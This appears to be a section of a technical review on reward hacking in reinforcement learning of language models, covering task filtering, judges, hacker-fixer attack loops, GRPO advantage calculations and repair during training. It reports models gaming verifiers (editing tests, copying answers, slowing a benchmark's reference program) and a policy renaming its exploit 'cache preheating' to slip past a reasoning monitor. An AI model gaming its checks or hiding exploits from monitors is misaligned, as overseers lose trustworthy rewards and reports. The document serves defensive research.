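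### Counting only legitimate passes

An audit of the verifier shows what a model could exploit. A developer can also have a judge read each accepted rollout to identify the exploits the reference model actually used, and then filter tasks on the legitimate pass rate ℓ instead of the overall pass rate p. With a perfect judge, this would solve the problem for the reference model, because every exploit-only task has ℓ = 0 and any filter that requires a legitimate pass would drop it.

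Real judges make mistakes. Suppose an exploit-only task has g = 0.25, the reference model makes eight rollouts, and the filter keeps the task if at least one pass escapes the judge. If the judge catches a fraction c of exploit passes, each rollout has a probability of 0.25(1 − c) of being an unflagged pass, and the task survives with probability

1 − (1 − 0.25(1 − c))⁸

Without a judge, the exploitable task passes the filter 90 percent of the time. With a judge that catches 65 percent of exploits, it still passes 52 percent of the time, and with one that catches 89 percent, it passes 20 percent of the time. A judge that is right most of the time can still be a poor filter because one missed exploit is enough to let the task through.

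The lower of these catch rates is realistic for some settings, because the judges that Ren and colleagues used on science questions did slightly worse. Those judges also flagged some clean solutions, so the benefit of stricter rules has to be weighed against the valid tasks they discard.

The next table compares four rules, each with eight rollouts, assuming the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of legitimate passes. The two valid tasks have no exploits, and the reference model solves them 10 and 50 percent of the time.

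| Rule for keeping a task | Exploit-only, 65% caught | Exploit-only, 89% caught | Valid, solved 10% | Valid, solved 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one pass, no judge | 90% | 90% | 57% | 99.6% |
| At least one unflagged pass | 52% | 20% | 53% | 99% |
| At least two unflagged passes | 15% | 2% | 16% | 94% |
| At least one pass and none flagged | 14% | 3% | 49% | 66% |

Requiring two unflagged passes works well against exploits, but with the weaker judge it removes the hard valid task almost as often as the exploit-only one. Dropping a task after any flagged pass is about equally effective against exploits and keeps most of the hard tasks that the simplest rule keeps. The valid tasks it loses are mainly easier ones, which produce more passes and so give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. It would drop a third of the tasks solved half the time.

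The last rule is therefore more useful for choosing which tasks to review than which to discard. A second judge or a person could check the flagged passes, which would restore most of the easier tasks.

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is optimistic. A judge may reliably recognise an edited test file and never notice a copied answer. Suppose it always catches the exploits in 65 percent of exploit-only tasks and always misses those in the other 35 percent. Requiring one unflagged pass then lets through 31 percent of exploit-only tasks, fewer than with independent errors, but requiring two lets through 22 percent, which is more than with independent errors. Dropping tasks with a flagged pass also lets through 31 percent, because the judge never flags the exploits it doesn't recognise. More rollouts would make tasks with those exploits more likely to get through.

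The judge also needs the full record of what the agent did. In the video task, the final text was identical to the correct answer, and only the earlier commands showed that the agent had copied it.

Running the ordinary filter first keeps the number of judgements manageable. In the worked pool of 10,000 tasks, eight rollouts per task would produce about 46,000 passes, mostly on easy tasks. The loosest two-sided filter leaves about 12,000 of these passes to judge. A developer should then apply the difficulty band again to the legitimate pass rate, ℓ. The harder of the two flawed tasks compared earlier (s = 0.05, g = 0.2) would drop out because its ℓ is below a typical minimum of 0.1.

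### Attacking the task

Judging the reference model's rollouts can't reveal an exploit that the model never tried. An attack run tests for such exploits directly by prompting a model to pass without doing the task.

The largest published audit of this kind is by Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. Three leading models attacked 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections, without seeing the verifiers' code. They produced 4,848 passing attempts, and a model judge classified 75 percent of these as exploits and the rest as legitimate solutions. At least one exploit was confirmed in 323 tasks (16 percent). The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false positives. The exploits became the Terminal Wrench dataset, which is described separately as having 331 tasks.

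A task can also have several independent exploits, so fixing one leaves the others. One audited task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process with the right name, or by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

Many of the 323 tasks have honest solutions, so the 16 percent isn't an estimate of exploit-only tasks. The figure also depends on the attackers, as Rajan's comparison of two models showed. Zhong and colleagues found that an attacker does better if it can read the verifier. In KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors, the score compares the submission's speed with that of a reference program. An attacker with access to the verifier found a way to slow down the reference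 program, and scored a speedup of more than 93,000 times. A stronger model without access didn't find this in 49 attempts. The developer already has the verifier's code, so there is no reason to withhold it from the attacker.

Attacks on code tasks are fairly cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls, or about 30 cents per task, to attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and run tests comparing passing patches with the reference solution.

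For questions with short final answers, a developer can use an attack that takes even less compute. The developer asks a model to answer without any working and removes the question if the model gets it right within a few tries. In eight tries, blind guessing among four options succeeds 90 percent of the time, while an answer with a 1 percent chance of being guessed comes up only about 8 percent of the time, so the test mainly removes questions that a model could get right by luck. The test becomes less informative as models improve, because a strong model may solve an easy problem without writing anything down. It also misses wrong answer keys unless the model happens to guess the incorrect answer in the key.

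#### Attacking and patching in a loop

Zhong and colleagues also used attacks to improve the verifiers. Their method alternates three roles, which they call hacker, fixer and solver:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the task without doing it.
2. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier to reject that exploit.
3. The solver tries the task honestly. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

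The cycle repeats up to ten times. The researchers ran it on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the results.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints that passed | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Tasks that fell to at least one of three such attacks | 55.8% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary attempts that passed | 76.1% | 65.2% |

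Attacks that used exploits already described by other researchers fell less, from 50 to 39 percent. The drop in ordinary passes is a substantial drawback. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to verifiers that had become too narrow, such as one that rejected a correct repair of a statistical program because the repair used a slightly different objective. Some of the lost passes might also have been unprompted exploits, which the new verifiers should reject. Rajan cites a later version of the method that reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench attacks from 69.9 to 12.1 percent.

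The solver is essential. On KernelBench, the researchers replaced it with the reference solution to save time. Attacks fell to zero, but by the end the verifier also rejected every ordinary solution. The reference solution never used the standard function for loading custom code, so nothing in the loop revealed that the fixer had blocked that function. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, ordinary solutions passed at their original rate and the attacks still failed. Checking that the reference solution passes is therefore a weak safeguard once a model has started rewriting the verifier.

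The solver check has a weakness on exploit-only tasks. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers exclude any task it can't pass, which makes this a one-sided pass-rate filter. If the solver passes through an exploit with probability g = 0.25 per attempt, an exploit-only task gets through 68 percent of the time. When the fixer then blocks the exploit, the solver can no longer pass, so the loop treats the patch as too strict and removes it. Unless someone also judges the solver's passes, the method can therefore keep the exploit that made the task look solvable. A task is suspect if the solver fails it after every patch.

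Some tasks cannot be fixed at this level. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Repairing instead of discarding

Discarding every task with a weak verifier can remove most of a pool, so developers have an incentive to repair such tasks instead. After GPT 5.6 Sol labelled the original TMax tasks, Ivison and colleagues used it to rewrite verifiers or clean up environments for 12,440 of them. The final set of 13,565 tasks consisted of these and the 1,125 clean tasks.

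Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B separately on the original and repaired tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite was 49.4 percent without training, 59.8 percent after training on the original tasks, and 65.6 percent after training on the repaired ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the scores were 20.5, 27.3 and 29.6 percent. The gain from repair is a little over two standard errors on Terminal-Bench Lite and about one on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They suggest that the repaired tasks offer fewer shortcuts. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the rate of exploits in either run, and no judge labelled the tasks again after the repair.

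A second look would have been worthwhile, because models often write bad tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the reference solutions failed 61.9 percent of those tests. If such a test rejects all correct solutions and some exploit still passes, the repair does more harm than the original flaw, because it turns a solvable task into one that is exploit-only for every model.

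Asking another model whether the repair worked didn't help much. The model read each test and judged whether it would block the exploit. Of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the test, 30 were wrong. After discarding tests that the reference solution failed, 16 of 42 were still wrong. The model judged seven hackable tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

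Repair works much better when execution results determine whether a repair is accepted. For wrong fixes that had passed in SWE-smith's training data, Rajan accepted a new test only if the reference solution passed it and the wrong fix failed it. A model produced such a test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes. The new test blocks the observed error, but a different exploit may still pass, and the test may reject other correct solutions. A repaired task therefore needs a new attack, and it needs new rollouts because its old pass rate was measured with a different verifier.

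Human repair is slower and also incomplete. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Afterwards, a single round of attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. If a developer can easily generate new tasks, discarding a defective one will often make more sense than repairing it, but repair is more attractive for tasks that took an expert days to write.

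### A rule for keeping tasks

Developers can combine these checks so that the expensive ones run on fewer tasks:

1. Run the reference solution and an empty solution, repeating any unexpected result. If the reference fails or the empty solution passes, repair the task or drop it, whatever its pass rate.
2. Have a model read the verifier and the environment, and remove obvious leaks and contradictions.
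3. Run the reference model and judge every pass on the tasks that fall inside the difficulty band. Send disputed passes to a second judge or a person.
4. Attack the tasks that remain, with a model at least as capable as the policy and with access to the verifier.
5. Decide by the legitimate pass rate and the exploits found, as in the table below.

| Legitimate passes | Exploit found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
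| Some, with ℓ inside the band | No | Keep |
| Some | Yes | Repair and measure again, or drop |
| None | Yes | Drop for this policy unless a repair succeeds |
| None | No | Set aside and try again with a stronger policy |

If a task has no reference solution, a person or a second judge needs to confirm that at least one passing attempt is legitimate. Otherwise, there is no evidence that a solution can pass without exploiting the task.

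In the worked pool, exploit-only tasks made up 3 percent of tasks before filtering and 9 percent after. Suppose half of those 300 tasks are impossible for anyone and the other half are only too hard for the reference model. The reference run removes the first 150. If the filter then requires at least one pass that the judge doesn't flag, a judge that catches 65 percent of exploits leaves about 78 of the other 150, which make up 2.8 percent of the filtered pool. With a judge that catches 89 percent, about 30 remain, or 1.1 percent. These rough estimates ignore false alarms and assume the judge's errors are independent. Together with the reference run, even the weaker judge is enough to cancel the increase caused by the pass-rate filter, before any attack.

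If it isn't practical to attack every task, the tasks with the lowest legitimate pass rates should come first. Early in training, a policy rarely solves these tasks legitimately, so if one has an exploit that the reference model missed, the policy would mostly learn that exploit from it.

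## What training does with the retained tasks, and checks during training

Even careful checks before training will miss some exploit-only tasks. Their effect on the policy depends largely on how often the policy finds the exploit and whether the same exploit works on other tasks.

### How training rewards a rare exploit

GRPO is a widely used group-relative method. Many implementations take each reward's difference from the group's average and divide it by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's normalized advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the chance of similar behaviour. If k of the K rollouts in a group pass with reward 1 and the rest fail with reward 0, the calculation for a pass is:

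1. The average reward is k/K, so a pass is 1 − k/K above it.
2. The standard deviation is √(k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives √((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | All passes added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 | −0.37 | 5.12 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
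| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures | 0 |

In a group of 16 rollouts, a lone pass gets nearly four times the advantage that each pass gets when eight succeed. Most of that difference comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the lone pass gets 0.94 and each of the eight gets 0.5. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the division inflates the advantage of a rare success, but that the total training signal per group still peaks when half the rollouts pass.

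On an exploit-only task, every pass is an exploit, so training reinforces only exploits. Suppose one of 16 rollouts on the altered counting problem adds the special case and the other 15 are correct functions. The update raises the chance of special-casing with a weight of 3.75 and lowers the chance of each correct function with a weight of 0.25, so the policy learns to avoid the right answer as well as to exploit the test.

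If a task has both honest and exploit passes, the verifier gives them the same reward, so training reinforces each kind in proportion to its number of passes. On the harder of the two flawed tasks compared earlier (s = 0.05, g = 0.2), 79 percent of the reinforcement goes to exploits.

### How much filtering changes the training signal

Filtering raised the exploit-only share of tasks in the worked pool from 3 to 9 percent, but most of the tasks it removed would have produced groups with uniform rewards, from which the policy learns nothing. So if the policy starts with the reference model's pass rates and trains on groups of eight, these advantages give exploits about 9 percent of the expected upward push before filtering and 10 percent after.

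The filter mainly speeds up learning. For each group sampled, the push toward exploits becomes 3 times as strong and the push toward honest solutions 2.7 times as strong. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps therefore gets about three times as much training on exploits, but the balance between exploits and honest solutions hardly changes. That balance depends mostly on the pool's ratio of exploit-only tasks to sound tasks with mixed results, and a pass-rate filter keeps most of both.

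These figures describe only the first updates. After that, the pass rates change.

### What repeated filtering adds

Some developers measure pass rates again before each stage or batch. As the policy learns an exploit, g rises and the task moves through the difficulty band. Once nearly every rollout passes, a two-sided filter drops the task because it looks mastered. In the developer's log, the pass rate rises from two in eight to eight in eight, as it would for a sound task that the policy had learned to solve.

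*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the AI training company Prime Intellect, shows mixed results rising and then collapsing. The experiments gave a model with one billion parameters a writing task with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". Variation in the bonus within groups peaked within two steps of when use of the word took off, when 34 to 58 percent of responses contained it. The variation then fell back to zero as nearly all responses came to include the word. The bonus was planted and no filter was running, so the experiments illustrate the change in signal but not how a filter responds to it.

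Dropping the task stops further training on it but doesn't undo what the policy has learned. It also removes the task from the current pool, so an audit of the pool late in training would miss the tasks with the most reliable exploits. The filter may also start keeping other tasks. If the policy tries its new shortcut on another exploit-only task and raises g there from 0.01 to 0.25, a filter that would usually have dropped that task will usually keep it. No published experiment appears to have tracked exploit-only tasks through repeated filtering, so these effects are predictions from the formulas.

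When a task's pass rate rises above the top of the difficulty band, a developer can have a judge read a few of its accepted rollouts before counting the task as mastered. This takes fairly little work, because a task usually leaves the band this way only once.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

The pass rate p can rise while the legitimate pass rate ℓ falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. Let q be the share of accepted rollouts that are exploits, so ℓ = p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, ℓ falls from 0.40 to 0.36, although the reward has improved. In general, ℓ falls whenever

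p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as exploits make up a larger share of accepted rollouts, and the right side is the correctness gained as more rollouts pass.

Whether q grows depends on exploits' share of the passes and on how learning carries over between kinds of response. Exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so a larger share tends to produce more pressure toward exploits. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour exploits over correct responses, or correct responses over exploits. If it favours correct responses over exploits strongly enough, q falls even though the verifier never penalizes an exploit.

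Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of passes that were exploits in a simple simulated learning problem. With a share of 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. With 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and with 0.5 it declined throughout the run. These thresholds need not apply to language models, but the results suggest that a few exploit-only tasks in a mostly sound pool may do little damage.

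They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included copying the hint, so it could already use the exploit when GRPO began.

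The theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. This assumption holds for tasks whose tests check too little, but not for the altered counting problem, whose test rejects every correct function. Training on such a task can also reduce correctness by discouraging the correct responses that the verifier rejects.

#### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues also prove that no test can reliably detect exploits from an ordinary training record, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient. They compare two versions of the same run, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are exploits. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the records have the same distribution, and any test based on them raises an alarm equally often in both versions.

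A judge that reads the rollouts can still help because it has knowledge that the proof excludes, namely its own understanding of what the task requires. Scoring more rollouts with the same verifier doesn't add this knowledge.

The researchers' own remedy uses audits to check whether accepted responses are correct. It adjusts each update to make the exploits they find less likely, leaving out the part of the adjustment that would change how fast the overall pass rate grows. In the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2 percent when every accepted response was audited, and to 95.2 percent when a random quarter were.

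### Where to spend a limited number of strong checks

Thoroughly checking every accepted rollout may take too many resources. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which rollouts to check first. Its method starts with the groups that have the fewest passes and checks every pass in a group before moving to the next, until it reaches a set budget.

The advantage table shows why this order makes sense. Checking eight passes in a single group of 16 can remove a total push toward exploits of at most 7.75, while the same number of checks on lone passes in eight different groups can remove a push of 30. Passes on harder tasks may also be more likely to be exploits, as in the earlier comparison of two tasks with the same flaw. Li and colleagues prove that their order is best among a limited class of methods if the value of a check doesn't rise with the number of passes in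 the group.

If a detected exploit gets the same reward as an ordinary failure and the group has no honest pass, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead set the exploit's reward below that of a failure, by the same margin that a pass is above it. A lone exploit then has an advantage of −3.75, compared with 3.75 when it is rewarded as a pass.

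They tested this in two environments with known exploits. In the LeetCode environment, a model solving programming problems can define its own test function, which the grader then runs. In Countdown-Code, a model must reach a target number by arithmetic, but can change the target in its own solution file. Training started from models whose exploits already made up about a quarter of rollouts, and continued for 40 steps. In LeetCode, with a budget of a third of all passes, the results were:

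| Passes that receive the strong check | Exploit rate in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

When the low-pass groups came first, exploits nearly disappeared within about ten steps. This ordering used about half as many checks as random selection because the check budget shrank as the number of passes fell. Across three runs, at most 0.3 percent of responses to held-out problems were exploits, compared with 49 to 62 percent after training with randomly chosen groups. Accuracy on those problems did not measurably differ.

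In Countdown-Code, a single run with random groups ended with an exploit rate of 50 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for low-pass groups. Here held-out accuracy was also 5.3 points higher.

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first helped only when detected exploits were rewarded less than failures. When the two got the same reward in LeetCode, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left an exploit rate of 46 percent, no better than checking eight random groups. The share of passes checked also mattered, since checking a fifth suppressed exploits but checking a tenth left exploit rates of 40 and 45 percent in two runs.

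Before training, Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage that exploits would receive under each method. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether exploits would die out in 33 of 39 runs, which supports using advantages to reason about what a policy will learn. The size of the total was less informative, since a method that reduced it further did worse in training.

The method assumes that the strong verifier is reliable. In these environments, the real test suite or a direct arithmetic check was available and took little compute. If a task has a wrong answer key or a contradictory specification, the strong verifier may have the same defect, and the policy would learn whatever satisfies both verifiers. The method is best suited to tasks where the strong verifier is reliable but slow.

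### Dropping, masking and repairing tasks during training

A developer who detects an exploit during training has to decide what to do with the task. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on 256 software repositories with deliberate loopholes. The repositories fell into eight families of 32, each with one kind of loophole, such as editable tests or exposed answers. The policy was a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 160 steps.

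With no defence, exploits were rare for about 50 steps and then spread quickly. They emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks, which the starting model solved at most 6 percent of the time, than on easy ones, which it solved more than 35 percent of the time. The advantage formula predicts a similar pattern, because an exploit gets a larger advantage when few honest attempts in its group pass. These results suggest that loopholes in the hardest retained tasks need attention first.

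The main results for each defence are below. Pass@8 is the share of 120 held-out tasks that the policy solved legitimately at least once in eight attempts. It was 24.2 percent before this training.

| Response to a suspected exploit | Exploits over all training steps | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Drop the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give the rollout no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
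| Leave the rollout out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Check low-pass groups with a perfect verifier | 0.17% | 40.0% |
| Repair the task | 0.06% | 46.7% |

#### The cost of dropping flagged tasks

Dropping tasks was the only one of these defences that failed to suppress exploits. This defence removed a repository as soon as the detector flagged one rollout on it. By step 55 it had removed 251 of the 256 repositories, leaving five for the last hundred steps. Exploits still made up 69 percent of rollouts in the final ten steps.

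The detector was good enough for filtering individual rollouts, since leaving the ones it flagged out of the update nearly eliminated exploits. But dropping whole tasks magnifies its false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of valid solutions, a group with 16 valid solutions has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one false flag and losing its task in one visit.

This is a reason not to drop solvable tasks on weak evidence during training. It applies less to removing a confirmed exploit-only task before training, because that task has no honest passes to lose. Excluding only the flagged rollouts is more cautious, but it left 18 percent of groups with no variation in reward and therefore no training signal.

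#### How the repair works

The repair method leaves the reward for the suspected exploit unchanged and fixes the task for later steps. Lu and colleagues chose this because penalties can teach a policy to hide its exploits. When they penalized exploits that a monitor found by reading the policy's reasoning and code, the policy began calling its use of exposed answers "cache preheating". After step 67, the monitor caught less than 1 percent of exploits.

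Their detector instead looks at what the code does, such as editing tests or reading files it shouldn't need. A larger Qwen model then proposes a change to the task, which takes effect only if it passes three checks:

1. The task's instructions and existing scored tests remain intact.
2. The detected exploit no longer passes.
3. The reference solution and any earlier solutions that looked legitimate still pass.

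The second and third checks help protect against false alarms. If a flagged solution is valid, a change that blocks it should also block the reference solution. The detector raised 448 false alarms across two repair runs, and these checks rejected every resulting repair.

Once a repair succeeds, the method tries the same change on similar repositories. Only 11 direct repairs and 341 copies were needed to cover all 256 repositories. Repair would probably be harder in an ordinary pool, where flaws may have less in common. Without copying, repairs made before training fixed only 9 repositories, and exploits took over as before. Copying raised that number to 192, reduced exploits to 0.05 percent and raised Pass@8 to 41.7 percent. Repairing during training plausibly adds a further gain, because some exploits appeared only as the policy improved, but each condition had only one training run.

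Some of those later exploits involved no tampering. In one task, the correct answer for numbers such as 3, 7 and 15 is the number's largest proper divisor. The public tests included only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy returned 1 for all such numbers, which is wrong for 15. To find such errors, Lu and colleagues generated new inputs and looked for passing solutions that gave different outputs. On 32 repositories with only two or three tests each, this reduced the exploit rate from 22.3 to 2.1 percent.

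#### What repair does to an exploit-only task

If a task is solvable but too hard for the policy, repair removes the exploit and the pass rate falls to zero. A repeated filter would then exclude the task until the policy can solve it. An impossible task is a bigger problem because its reference solution already fails. Unless a repair also corrects the faulty test, it cannot pass the third check, and the exploit remains available. The reference run described earlier should have removed such tasks before training.

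Without a reference solution, the method waits for a passing rollout that the detector does not flag. If a task can be passed only through an exploit, that rollout must be an exploit that the detector missed, and the third check would then protect that exploit. The loop that attacks and patches tasks before training has the same weakness.

The timing of repair also matters. When repair began after the policy had learned to exploit its tasks, the exploit rate on the training repositories fell from 88 percent to zero within two steps. On held-out repositories that still had loopholes, it was 86 percent even after 80 more steps. The policy had stopped using loopholes that no longer worked, but it still found and exploited others.

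Li and colleagues started their study after exploits had spread. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 3,000 examples of exploits before reinforcement learning, although the model used no exploits on the held-out tasks at that point. Neither study therefore shows how often exploiting begins in ordinary training.

### An experiment in which weak tests did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which Rajan cites, Zhang (2026) directly tested whether weak verifiers harm training and found almost no effect. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

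Both models improved, and after 400 steps the one trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on held-out problems, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This interval excludes a loss of 1.5 points, the limit set in advance, but not a loss of up to 0.42 points.

The weak tests rewarded wrong programs. On problems where an audit before training had found weak tests, 45.9 percent of rewarded rollouts failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other problems. Some of these failures came from faults in the stronger tests, but Zhang examined all 2,821 failures and confirmed that 47.6 percent were wrong programs.

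#### Evidence on exploit-only tasks

The experiment also provides some of the best evidence on how exploit-only tasks behave. Zhang calls a task fully leaky if every passing solution in the initial audit failed the stronger tests. If the stronger tests are right, such a task is exploit-only for that model. Among the training groups on these tasks with at least one pass, 76.8 percent also had at least one failure. These mixed groups averaged 3.8 passes in eight rollouts, and only 14.9 percent of them contained any solution that passed the stronger tests.

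Any such group would be enough for a two-sided filter to keep the task. This supports the weakest premise of the selection argument, that models can pass exploit-only tasks at middling rates. The evidence doesn't include a count of tasks before and after filtering, though Zhang's rollout records contain most of the data needed for one. Some fully leaky tasks may also be sound tasks with faulty extra tests.

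Groups in which every pass was false were also fairly common across the whole training set, making up 12 to 14 percent of groups with any pass, depending on which of three model families was trained. In these groups, training reinforced only programs that failed the stronger tests.

#### Why the damage may have been small

The share of rewards going to false passes stayed about the same during training, starting at about 14.5 percent and ending at 15.2. Zhang also found no growth in longer runs (800 steps) with the two other families, although one of these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate increase. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes instead of teaching a new strategy.

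These false passes were also mostly specific to individual problems. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for known signs of deliberate exploits found none. A policy that learns a wrong program for one exercise can reuse little of it on the next, whereas a policy that learns to replace the test function, as in LeetCode, can earn rewards on every problem with the same loophole. This difference could explain why exploits took over in one setting and stayed level in the other, though the models, tasks and starting points also differed.

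The result is a reason to expect less harm from ordinary weak tests in small models. It covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises, where finding a loophole may be harder than writing the function. It also doesn't test a pass-rate filter, because both versions used the same unfiltered problems.

### Middling difficulty and middling pass rates

Prime Intellect reports a result that seems to favour difficulty filtering. In the experiments with the word "silver", the model also had to follow several writing rules, such as using no commas. The reward combined a visible score for the rules with the hidden bonus. Changing how the visible score worked made it easier or harder to improve:

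| Visible score | Change during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must be satisfied | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

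The model took longest to learn the exploit on tasks of medium difficulty. When responses differ in how well they do the task, those differences also affect the update, which reduces the bonus's influence. If all responses do equally well or equally badly, only the bonus separates them. Medium difficulty only delayed the exploit, however, and in all five versions at least half of responses eventually used the word.

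This is consistent with the selection argument because the visible score measures how well the model does the intended task, so it is closer to the legitimate pass rate ℓ than to p. An exploit-only task with a middling pass rate therefore corresponds to the version in which the visible score stayed near zero and the exploit spread fastest. Filtering on ℓ would select the tasks that were most resistant to exploits.

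The comparison isn't exact, because the hidden bonus was added to the visible score, so even a perfect response could gain by including the word. With a pass-or-fail verifier, an honest solution already earns the full reward. The exploit can still spread, however. In the LeetCode environment, a response can both solve the problem and define its own test function, and training then rewards both behaviors. With random audits of whole groups, 84 to 95 percent of the policy's responses ended up defining their own tests, far more than the share that needed them to pass.

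The same experiments show that training can make a very rare exploit common. In a story-writing task with no rules, one version rewarded the word "Tuesday", which the model initially used in 0.16 percent of stories. After 100 steps, it used the word in 48 percent. Eight rollouts from a reference model would almost never include an exploit that rare, but training samples far more rollouts and can reinforce the exploit when it appears.

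Prime Intellect also added a rule against using the letter "v", so a response containing "silver" could no longer get a perfect visible score. The exploit spread faster anyway, because the rule also made honest improvement harder. Repairs that make a verifier too narrow could have the same effect.

### Effects beyond the exploited tasks

The policy may also learn something more general than how to pass a particular test. Rajan reports that MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalized to broader misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour outside those environments.

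Zhang points out that the MBPP errors did not involve the cheating that seems to produce this wider effect. A program that is wrong by mistake and one written deliberately to defeat its test can earn the same reward, but training on them may change the policy in different ways. Counting exploit-only tasks is therefore not enough to estimate the harm, because a few tasks that reward deliberate cheating could do more harm than many that accept an honest mistake.
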